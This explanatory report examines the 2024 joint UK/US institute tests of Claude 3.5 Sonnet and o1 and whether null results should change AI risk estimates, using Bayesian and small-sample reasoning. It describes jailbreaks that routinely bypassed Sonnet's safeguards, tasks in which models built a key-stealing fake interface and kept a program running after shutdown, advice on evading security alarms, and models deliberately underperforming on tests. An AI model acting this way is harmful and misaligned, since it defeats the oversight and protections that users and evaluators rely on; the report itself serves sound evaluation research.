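# Do government tests that find no dangerous capability in an AI model change estimates of AI risk?

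## What is government pre-deployment testing, and what counts as a null result?

In government pre-deployment testing, a state body examines a new AI model before its developer releases it to the public. The models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can answer questions, write programs and, with the right software, operate a computer. The testers look mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. In late 2024 a British and an American institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and most of what they published was modest or inconclusive. Whether such results should change estimates of the danger from AI depends first on who the testers were, what they did and what they could have found.

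### The two institutes

The UK institute came first, launched by the British government on 2 November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the launch as putting an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, on a permanent footing. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to the same paper, the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions, and does not aim to designate any system as "safe" through its tests. The AI Safety Institute reported that by early 2024 it had begun testing models before their release.

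The US institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so they could not force either company to hand over or delay a model. The US and UK governments had already agreed to cooperate in a memorandum of 1 April 2024, which set out plans for a shared approach to evaluation and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model (UK government, 2024, *Collaboration on the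 safety of AI*). The joint tests at the end of that year went further, since neither model was public yet.

Both bodies have since changed their names and narrowed their aims, so documents from different years use different names for them. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Another new name followed in 2026, when the federal government began to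 use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the official description of the American institute under its present name. The institute's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That is narrower than the scope in the British founding paper, whose four priorities also included loss of control, meaning that human overseers could no longer effectively constrain what a system does. A programme that keeps to demonstrable risks will produce no result, null or otherwise, on a harm that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate.

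Since June 2026 the United States has also had a classified track. Under Executive Order 14409, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, national security agencies build a secret benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House settled the details in August, but it has not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Britain has a problem with access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,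 relayed reports that the UK institute would not get the two companies' new models to test.

### How the testers work

For the Claude test the institutes drew on four methods, which they set out in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

The simplest kind of test is question answering. The model receives questions with known answers, another model usually grades its replies, and a person who knows the answers checks the grading. A typical question might be a multiple-choice one about how to carry out a step in biological research. Scale AI recently developed a set called DualChem in partnership with the US institute. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and the best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Question sets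 let testers cover many topics quickly. The AI Safety Institute (2024) called such automated tests "broad but shallow" and used them to decide what to investigate more closely.

Agent tasks come closer to real use. Testers put the model in a virtual environment, give it software tools and a goal, and let it work until it succeeds or runs out of allowed actions. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of roughly 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

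In expert probing, which the institutes call qualitative probing, a specialist studies the model as it operates and makes a judgement, whereas the other methods produce a score. For example, a virologist might ask the model why an experiment failed, then judge whether its advice would help a beginner fix the problem or mislead them further.

The last method is red teaming, in which specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards. They usually use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model answer a request it should refuse, such as a forbidden question written as dialogue for a novel. Red teaming tests whether users can get access to an ability the developer meant to block, while the other three methods test whether the model has the ability. The institutes red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past its safeguards in most cases. Their published account of the o1 test, NIST's *Pre-Deployment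 Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, lists only the other three methods.

All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, agent software or further training. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better suited to tool use might still have scored higher on many of the tests. Access to bioinformatics software raised both models' scores on the biology questions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could do with more effort or better methods. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote about this problem in 2023, before the first joint test, calling it an "evaluation-capability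 gap", in which evaluators underestimate a system.

A raw score is also hard to interpret without a comparison, so the institutes run the same tests on reference models, which are already public. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its earlier version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. A month later, they used the upgraded Sonnet as a reference model for o1. Because the reference models change as new models are released, "no better than the reference models" refers to a different level of ability each time.

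Most people want to know how much a model would help a person who meant harm. This is called uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. None of the four methods measures uplift directly, because none compares people who have the model with people who do not, so a reader has to infer it from what the model did by itself. The AI Safety Institute did list human uplift studies among its techniques in February 2024, using existing tools such as internet search for comparison. Its early work found that search and language models often gave people broadly the same information. A model's coaching and troubleshooting might sometimes give an advantage over search, but the models were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. Methods for testing uplift are still unsettled, and the US institute has a draft guide open for public comment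 until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

### Three forms of null result

A null result is one in which testers did not find the dangerous capability they were looking for, or found that the model did no better than models already public. This definition covers three quite different situations that will look much the same to a hurried reader, because in each case the report contains no warning.

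The plainest kind of null result is one in which the model tries the tasks and fails. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the days between its release and the planned publication of its weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. In one test, it had to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. Kimi K3's zero is informative because other models succeeded. If every model had scored zero, the tasks might have been impossible or the test set-up broken.

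A relative null result says only that the model did no better than its reference models. The o1 report is mostly of this kind: NIST found performance largely "on par with the reference models", except on some cryptography challenges. That is a statement about the distance between models, and it leaves open how capable any of them is. Kimi K3 shows how much can hide there. It came out "significantly below" the leading models on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average against their 28.5, and yet in one of ten attempts it completed the entire attack. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so the finding does not extend to well-guarded targets.)

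A relative null result is useful because a new model that can do nothing beyond what public models already do may add little danger when released. This holds only if the comparison is with models as the public can use them. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A model that is weaker than its rivals in tests can therefore still give ordinary users more hacking ability.

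A null result can also be inconclusive, in which case it is closer to having no test than to having a pass. On one set of 40 hacking challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 and the best reference model solved 14. NIST cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error, and calls the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. Faults like those in o1's tool use also make a result inconclusive, since a low score may reflect the fault rather than the model's ability.

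A withheld finding does not count as a null result, because leaving a finding out of a report is no evidence that the testers found no dangerous capability. The UK institute, for example, tested both 2024 models for biological capabilities but did not publish its findings.

### What a result can be evidence about

A risk estimate is a stated probability of harm, and it is usable only if it specifies the harm, the models that would cause it and the date by which it would happen. People who read that a test found nothing dangerous tend to say that "the risk" has gone down, which could mean at least three things.

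Estimates of AI risk could mean estimates of what the tested model can do. A null result is direct evidence about that, and a well-run test with strong elicitation may almost settle the question for the tasks it covers.

An estimate of AI risk could mean an estimate of the harm that this model's release will cause, such as the probability that someone uses it within a year to shut down a hospital network. That depends on the model's capability, but also on whether the safeguards hold, how many people with bad intentions get access, what they could have done with a search engine or a rival model, and how well the targets defend themselves. NIST makes a related point about the safeguard tests, whose results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". A null result on capability should usually lower this estimate, but how much depends on the other factors.

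Or they could mean the long-run risk of catastrophe from AI, for example the probability that AI systems of any kind cause the deaths of a billion people before 2100. Almost all of that risk comes from models that do not exist yet. The AI Safety Institute tested a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A null result for one of the 2021 models would have been correct, but a poor predictor of what models could do two years later. One test can still slightly shift the long-run estimate of someone who had expected faster progress. But that estimate also depends heavily on whether people will keep control of far more capable systems and whether governments will act in time, and the test gives less information about those questions.

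Keeping these estimates separate matters for cooperation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the risks of AI "inherently global in nature" and argued that countries must work together to address them. A state or company that takes precautions spends its own money and time, while others share the benefit. One that thinks the risk is small has less reason to contribute. If a government treats a null result on one model's hacking skills as evidence about the long-run risk, it may reduce its support for joint measures because of a test that had little bearing on the reason for them.

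## What did the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 report?

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their results on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published those results on 18 December. The companies saw initial findings before release, but the public did not. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned that the institutes had tested Sonnet. OpenAI (2024) also mentioned the joint test in its system card for o1 (a document that describes a model and its safety tests) but left out the results.

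The Sonnet test was the first time the two institutes shared results from parallel testing, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They cooperated on methods and interpretation, but each ran its own tests, so most of the scores below come from only one institute.

Both models are long out of date. Neither could reliably solve hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years of experience, but models first succeeded at expert-level tasks in 2025, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The scores are now useful mainly as an example of what a government test can find and how the testers describe it.

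US AISI and UK AISI published the details in two technical reports, one on Sonnet and one on o1 (2024). The table compares each model with the best reference model in the same test. Two cells have two numbers because the institutes published both.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
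| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving AI models, MLAgentBench (US) | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has failed and try again. The bottom three rows give average success on a single attempt. The MLAgentBench row uses its own scale, explained below.

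### Hacking

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find and submit a secret string of characters, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The US institute took its challenges from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public collection drawn from four professional-level competitions. In one challenge, the model receives the files of a login page that asks for one-time codes. It has to notice that the files reveal a username and password, then exploit a programming mistake to get past the one-time codes. The time the first human team needed, a rough measure of difficulty, ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours across the challenges.

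Sonnet scored about the same as the best reference model, but o1 did better, solving 18 of the 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. o1 solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. Its 45% success rate had a standard error of 8 percentage points, so even this lead is less certain than it looks. Still, o1's result is the clearest sign in either report of a new model doing something that the public models tested beside it could not.

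Results differed sharply by difficulty. All the models solved most of the easy challenges, usually in most of their attempts. No model in either test solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar limit at 11 minutes, using their own agent software with models including GPT-4o and o1-preview. When the US institute used different software and allowed ten attempts per challenge, both of those models solved a 75-minute challenge once. The limit found in a test may therefore depend partly on how the test is run.

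The UK institute had its own set of 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition. Specialists in offensive hacking wrote the other 32 privately, so the solutions to those 32 were less likely to be in the models' training data. Expert reviewers rated each task's difficulty from 0 to 6.

| Level | Skill needed | Tasks in the UK set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cybersecurity skill | None |
| 1 | Technical non-expert, such as a software engineer new to security | Most tasks are at level 1 or 2 |
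| 2 | Apprentice, with 1–3 years of professional experience | Most tasks are at level 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Practitioner, with 3–10 years | A few |
| 4 | Expert, a veteran with deep knowledge | Two |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | None |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | None |

The same task can have different ratings in different fields of hacking. For example, escaping from a "chroot jail", a closed-off part of a file system, counts as level 2 for exploiting vulnerabilities but level 1 for working with networks. The institute had identified nine fields and left three out of the exercise: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure.

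Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 tasks at level 1 and 36% of the 14 at level 2. GPT-4o solved 52% at level 1 and none at level 2. Three tasks at practitioner level or above were not solved by any model in the Sonnet test. On planning and carrying out an attack, the field closest to what a real intruder does, Sonnet solved about 70% of the level 1 tasks but failed all eight that needed more skill. The institute said that its automated tests did not cover this field well enough to support strong conclusions.

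The UK institute also investigated some of Sonnet's failures by having people help it. In a task called "My Place", Sonnet consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities, but even with extra hints it could not exploit a flaw in the cryptography, which was the core of the task. In another task, the testers gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program, and it still could not write a working attack. In a third, which required redirecting victims to a false internet address, it found all the devices on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Failures like these are better evidence of a real limit than a low score is, because a confusing prompt or an unlucky start can no longer explain them.

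The UK institute published no assisted attempts of this kind for o1. In the automated tests, o1 solved 79% of the level 1 tasks, while the upgraded Sonnet, now a reference model, solved 90%. The gap in most fields was within the margin of error. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved nothing that other models had not solved, and Sonnet solved one practitioner-level task that o1 failed. (Sonnet had solved no task at that level a month earlier, and its score on apprentice tasks had also risen, from 36% to 46%.)

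The British institute reported one finding without a score. In additional tests, o1-preview could warn users that a technique it recommended might set off security alarms and advise them on how to avoid this. The institute thought o1 could probably do the same. Such advice would be useful to an attacker, but a count of captured flags doesn't measure the ability to give it.

### Biology

The US institute tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. It used five of the eight categories, 1,166 questions in all:

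- 600 on DNA and protein sequences
- 244 on tables from research papers
- 181 on figures from research papers
- 108 on laboratory protocols, including how to fix experiments that go wrong
- 33 on molecular cloning, which means making and copying new combinations of DNA

Experts with PhD-level training had also answered the LAB-Bench questions, so the institute could compare the models with people. The experts could use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so the institute tested the models on these two categories both without tools and with a programming environment that included standard biology packages.

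Without the tools, Sonnet scored significantly below the experts in every category except tables, where it did about as well as they did. With them, it scored slightly above the experts on sequences and also beat the other models there, but the tools made no clear difference on cloning. Testing Sonnet only without the tools would not have shown that it could match experts on sequences. The institute regarded the results with tools as more realistic, since ordinary users can often get similar software.

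o1 also did about as well as the experts on tables, and with tools it came close to them on sequences. It looked weaker on cloning, protocols and figures. On cloning, however, the institute tried another method: it asked each question 20 times and took o1's most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 with tools matched the experts, though on only 33 questions. The institute did not repeat the exercise on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

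A model can also score well on multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong answers without knowing the right one. To check this, the US institute rewrote 200 sequence questions so that o1 and the reference models had to supply the answer. Scores generally fell, so the original format probably overstated what the models understood. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for the length of a DNA fragment when the answer key listed 379, so strict marking of the new format probably understated how useful the models' answers would be.

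None of these questions tested the danger directly. The US institute wrote in the Sonnet report that it had tested only practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons. After testing o1, the institute was still uncertain how the model's biology abilities might translate into real-world risks, and it recommended laboratory studies of uplift. Because the UK institute withheld its findings, the public biology results are only a partial comparison with experts on general skills. In that comparison, the models sometimes matched or outperformed the experts.

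### Software and AI development

The institutes tested programming for two reasons. Models that can improve other models may speed up AI development, and a model that is poor at hacking might still help someone build one that is good at it.

The US institute used nine tasks from a public collection called MLAgentBench. Each gives the model a small AI system to improve, for example one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% usually means matching the best human entry on a public leaderboard. Sonnet's average of 57% was the highest in its test, but its lead over its earlier version was not statistically significant. Its performance was also uneven, and on a task to make a language model run faster, it scored 10% while the earlier version scored 47%.

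o1 averaged 48%, level with the best reference models. When the institute counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 reached 81%, o1-preview 78% and the upgraded Sonnet 73%. A developer who can check the results would keep the best attempt and discard the others, so these higher figures are arguably closer to what the models could contribute in practice.

The UK institute used a wider mix of tasks, which take human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. It adapted just over half of the task groups from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sonnet scored slightly higher than its earlier version in software engineering and clearly higher than all the reference models in general reasoning, which included research questions and problems to solve with unreliable tools. The machine learning tasks were very hard for every model. Sonnet's 5% is the average of 10% on repairing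 a faulty training run and zero on writing a fast program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. The institute acknowledged that it had run some tasks fewer times than intended and might have recorded some technical faults as model failures.

o1 was about level with o1-preview in general reasoning but well behind Sonnet in software engineering. Its poorest result by comparison was on the tasks with unreliable tools, where it succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. The faults in o1's own tool use may be part of the reason.

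Two of the tasks that the UK institute classed as software engineering are more obviously connected with danger. One asked the model to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that would steal users' access keys. In the o1 test, o1 succeeded in three of ten attempts and Sonnet in six. The other asked the model to make sure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the model had been shut down, even if an adversary tried to prevent this. o1 solved 57% of this task's 28 versions at least once in ten attempts, and Sonnet solved 71%.

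These were small exercises in artificial settings, and the models were following instructions, so the results do not show that either model would resist a shutdown without being instructed to. But the models did succeed at the kind of task that people worry about. These successes appear in a long table in the technical report, but NIST left them out of its public summary, which gave only the average for software engineering.

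### Safeguards

The clearest result of the Sonnet test was that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. Jailbreaks got past them in most of the American tests, and NIST reported that the British testers could also get around them "routinely".

The US institute took requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs and other illegal activities from a public collection called HarmBench. A separate AI model graded each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, where 1 was a refusal or a useless reply. When the testers made the requests directly, 98% of Sonnet's answers scored 1. They then used four jailbreaks that they had found publicly or received from the UK institute, with little or no modification. With each jailbreak, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5.

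The UK institute reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that it had developed for the earlier version of Sonnet. With it, the earlier version had complied with 99% of HarmBench requests on the first attempt. The upgraded version complied with 78%, so Anthropic's upgrade had made the model somewhat more resistant, but compliance rose to 98% when the testers could try up to five times. The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less able, since its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it.

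When Sonnet was operating as an agent, with tools and a harmful goal, a simpler attack raised the share of tasks on which it complied from 13% to 84%. One public jailbreak was less effective, succeeding on 19% of requests within 20 attempts, down from 53% on the earlier version. The UK institute still concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models.

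A user who breaks the safeguards may still not obtain a working weapon. When the UK institute asked harmful questions, it mostly checked whether the model complied and did not check whether its answers were correct. The institutes also tested only the safeguards built into the model, and a company can take other measures, such as watching for suspicious accounts. Working safeguards might have made even a very capable Sonnet hard to misuse, but these did not hold, so any reassurance has to come mainly from what the model was unable to do in the other tests.

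The published o1 report has no section on safeguards, and the version the institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for release, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's tests of its own product. OpenAI reported that o1 avoided unsafe answers to 92% of a difficult set of prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and called the o1 family its most robust models so far. Its jailbreak tests used methods that were already known. These results are some evidence of improvement, but they do not show how easily the institutes' specialists could have bypassed o1's safeguards.

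### Numbers that do not agree

The o1 report gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice-level hacking tasks. In the summary of the hacking results, o1 solved 46% of them, the same as the best reference model, Sonnet. In the body of the report, o1 solved 36% and Sonnet 46%. NIST's public summary also gives 36% for o1, so the 46% is probably a mistake. The discrepancy matters a little because it determines whether o1 matched Sonnet at this level or trailed it by ten percentage points.

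Even the lower figure, 36%, is not quite right. The report puts the number of apprentice-level tasks at 13, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. Five out of 14 does, and the Sonnet report had 14 tasks. Elsewhere, the institutes report that o1 solved 60% of three tasks about operating systems, which is impossible if each task counts as either solved or unsolved.

The AI development results contain similar discrepancies. The Sonnet report gives the best reference model's score on MLAgentBench as 48% in the summary and 46% in the table of results. The o1 report describes nine MLAgentBench tasks but gives scores for eight, leaving out one about predicting house prices, and its averages match the eight. None of these errors would turn a modest result into an alarming one, but they suggest that the institutes worked quickly and that a difference of a few points is too unreliable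 to support an argument.

### What the institutes declined to conclude

The institutes did not declare any model free of dangerous capabilities in either report. In both, they wrote that their results "should not be interpreted as an indication" of whether a system is safe or appropriate for release. They called their assessment partial and said that judging the size and probability of a risk would require information the tests did not cover.

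The institutes mainly reported that the new models did about as well as public ones, but they warned that their tests could not reliably compare capabilities. Agent software may suit one model better than another. The testers had adapted theirs especially to the two versions of Sonnet, which made them less likely to miss a large advance by the upgraded version but may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They also gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, whatever it cost to run, and spent much less than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks. A user willing to spend more might get better results from any of these models.

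The UK institute said that the constraints of the exercise kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's capabilities. Its 47 hacking tasks could not have measured a very high limit in any case. Solving all of them would have shown that a model could do some expert-level work, but not whether it could match a nation state's hackers.

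## How far should a null result move a risk estimate?

The institutes left readers to decide what their results meant for the danger from AI. A reader who has some idea how good a test is can use probability theory to revise an estimate in light of the result, at least on a single question such as whether a new model has a particular ability. It is much harder to use that estimate to work out the probability that anyone will come to harm.

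### Bayes' rule

In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey counts an observation as evidence against a hypothesis if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is. By this definition, a null result is evidence against danger whenever a dangerous model would be less likely than a harmless one to produce it, though the evidence may be very weak.

Bayes' rule gives its strength. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

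odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger is not real. For a null result it depends on two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the probability that the test finds a dangerous capability when the model has it, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it seems to find one when the model does not. This gives:

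likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could break into a small company's network by itself, and that the test for this has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how each result should change the reader's estimate.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Estimate after a null result | Estimate after a positive result |
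|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 31% |

These numbers come from counting results for 1,000 hypothetical models of this kind, 100 of which have the ability. A test with 50% sensitivity misses 50 of the 100 and correctly clears 855 of the other 900. Of the 905 null results, 50 (5.5%) come from models with the ability.

So the same published finding of no dangerous capability could justify cutting the estimate by almost nine-tenths or by about a seventh, depending entirely on the test's sensitivity. Sensitivity may be low because testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities or because the model deliberately underperformed.

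The false-alarm rate matters much less here. If it were 20% instead of 5%, a null result from the test with 50% sensitivity would leave the estimate at 6.5% instead of 5.5%. A positive result would raise the estimate to only 22% instead of 53%.

Failing an easy test can therefore be more reassuring than failing a realistic one. If 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass a quiz on basic skills that any capable attacker needs, passing would raise the 10% estimate only to 17%, while failing would lower it to 1.1%. US AISI (2024) made a similar point about its biology questions in the Sonnet report, writing that multiple-choice tests are particularly useful when they show that a model knows much less than trained experts. Once a model matches the experts, testers need other methods.

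Two readers can correctly apply Bayes' rule to the same null result and still disagree, because the rule does not supply their starting estimates. If a test has 50% sensitivity, a null result lowers a starting estimate of 50% to 34%, and one of 1% to 0.5%.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Anyone who would be more worried after a positive result must be at least slightly less worried after a null one. An essay on the website Read the Sequences named this principle conservation of expected evidence. The present estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. The essay's example of breaking the rule comes from the witch trials, where running away counted as proof of an accused woman's guilt, and so did staying, because the devil must have held her back.

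For the test with 50% sensitivity, the probability of a positive result is 9.5%, made up of 5% for real detections and 4.5% for false alarms. A positive result would raise the estimate from 10% to about 52.6%. A null result, with a probability of 90.5%, would lower it to about 5.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average to 10%, the reader's starting estimate (0.095 × 52.6% + 0.905 × 5.5%). In general, according to the Alignment Forum, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

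It can therefore be consistent to find a positive result alarming and a null result almost uninformative. If a test has only 5% sensitivity but a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a positive result raises the 10% estimate to 85%, and a null result lowers it to 9.6%. But a reader who would be alarmed by a positive result can't consistently give a null result no weight at all, or treat it as a sign that the model is hiding something worse.

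By the same principle, a government cannot expect testing to make it less worried on average. Officials who are sure they will feel safer after a test should either feel safer already or doubt that the test could find anything. Testing is useful because officials can make different decisions depending on the result.

### What small samples allow

The examples so far treat a test result as either positive or null. The 2024 tests mostly gave scores on small sets of tasks, and a score only estimates how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind.

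Sonnet solved 5 of 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks, or 36%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 16% to 61% by the Wilson method, or 13% to 65% by the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method. A model that solves one in six such tasks could plausibly get this score, and so could one that solves three in five.

US AISI and UK AISI used error bars of one standard error each way, which miss the true value about a third of the time. For Sonnet's score, the bars run from roughly 22% to 49%. The institutes' formula also understates uncertainty when a model fails every task. It is based on how much results vary between tasks, so if every result is a failure, the standard error is zero, even with only two tasks.

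A better way to interpret a run of failures is to calculate the highest true success rate that could plausibly produce it. In the British tests, o1 solved no hacking task above apprentice level, so it failed both expert-level tasks. A model that could solve 78% of such tasks would still fail two out of two about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore consistent with any true success rate up to 78%. The table applies the same calculation to other tasks from the two reports.

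| Model and tasks | Tasks failed | Highest true rate that fits |
|---|---|---|
| o1, expert-level hacking (UK) | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| Sonnet, network tasks above non-expert level (UK) | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Sonnet, planning and executing attacks above non-expert level (UK) | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| o1, Cybench challenges that took humans over 75 minutes (US) | 16 of 16 | 17% |

The failures on the long Cybench challenges are fairly good evidence of a limit, at least with the agent software that the American institute used. The failures on expert-level tasks are hardly evidence of one. These bounds also depend on the tasks being a random sample of the ones that matter, and they weren't, because the British set left out whole fields of hacking.

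### How much a clean sheet can prove

More trials would narrow these ranges, but for rare harms the number needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated where this happens. The paper's central idea is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, given the number of trials testers can run.

Kaur's main case is a model that usually refuses harmful requests but occasionally complies. The reader compares two possibilities: a worrying rate of harmful answers, p, and an acceptable rate, for example half of p. If the testers send n prompts and get no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is:

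((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ

For 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench, and a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 0.77. That would lower an initial estimate of 10% to 7.9%. The null result is weak evidence because a model with the worrying rate would still produce one 59% of the time.

How far a null result moves the estimate depends heavily on how rare the harm is. In the table below, the third column shows the result of applying Kaur's likelihood ratios to a starting estimate of 10%, and the last column shows how many prompts are needed to cut the odds to a tenth of their starting value.

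| Worrying rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean answers | A 10% estimate becomes | Prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.8% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 7.9% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 9.8% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | just under 10% | 460,514 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, finding no dangerous answers cannot halve the odds that a model is dangerous when such answers occur less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that if help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that it is this rare, since nobody has good figures.

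A test that finds no harmful answers always puts an upper limit on how often the model gives them. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate is below about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. That limit is low enough to be useful for common harms, but too high to reassure anyone about catastrophic ones.

Kaur also defends benchmarks, partly by comparing a test with no harmful answers to a test with exactly one. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the single harmful answer is stronger evidence, and above it, the clean result is stronger.

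This is weaker support for clean results than it sounds. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a bad model should give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one two or three, so a single harmful answer also suggests that the model is acceptable, though less strongly than none would. A single harmful answer counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean result counts for it, only when the worrying rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

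The comparison also concerns how often a model does something harmful, whereas government capability tests usually measure whether it can do it at all. For that question, one success that testers can reproduce is close to proof. Kaur accepts this, and adds that a null result on a rare event has a likelihood ratio of about 1 here, however many prompts the testers send.

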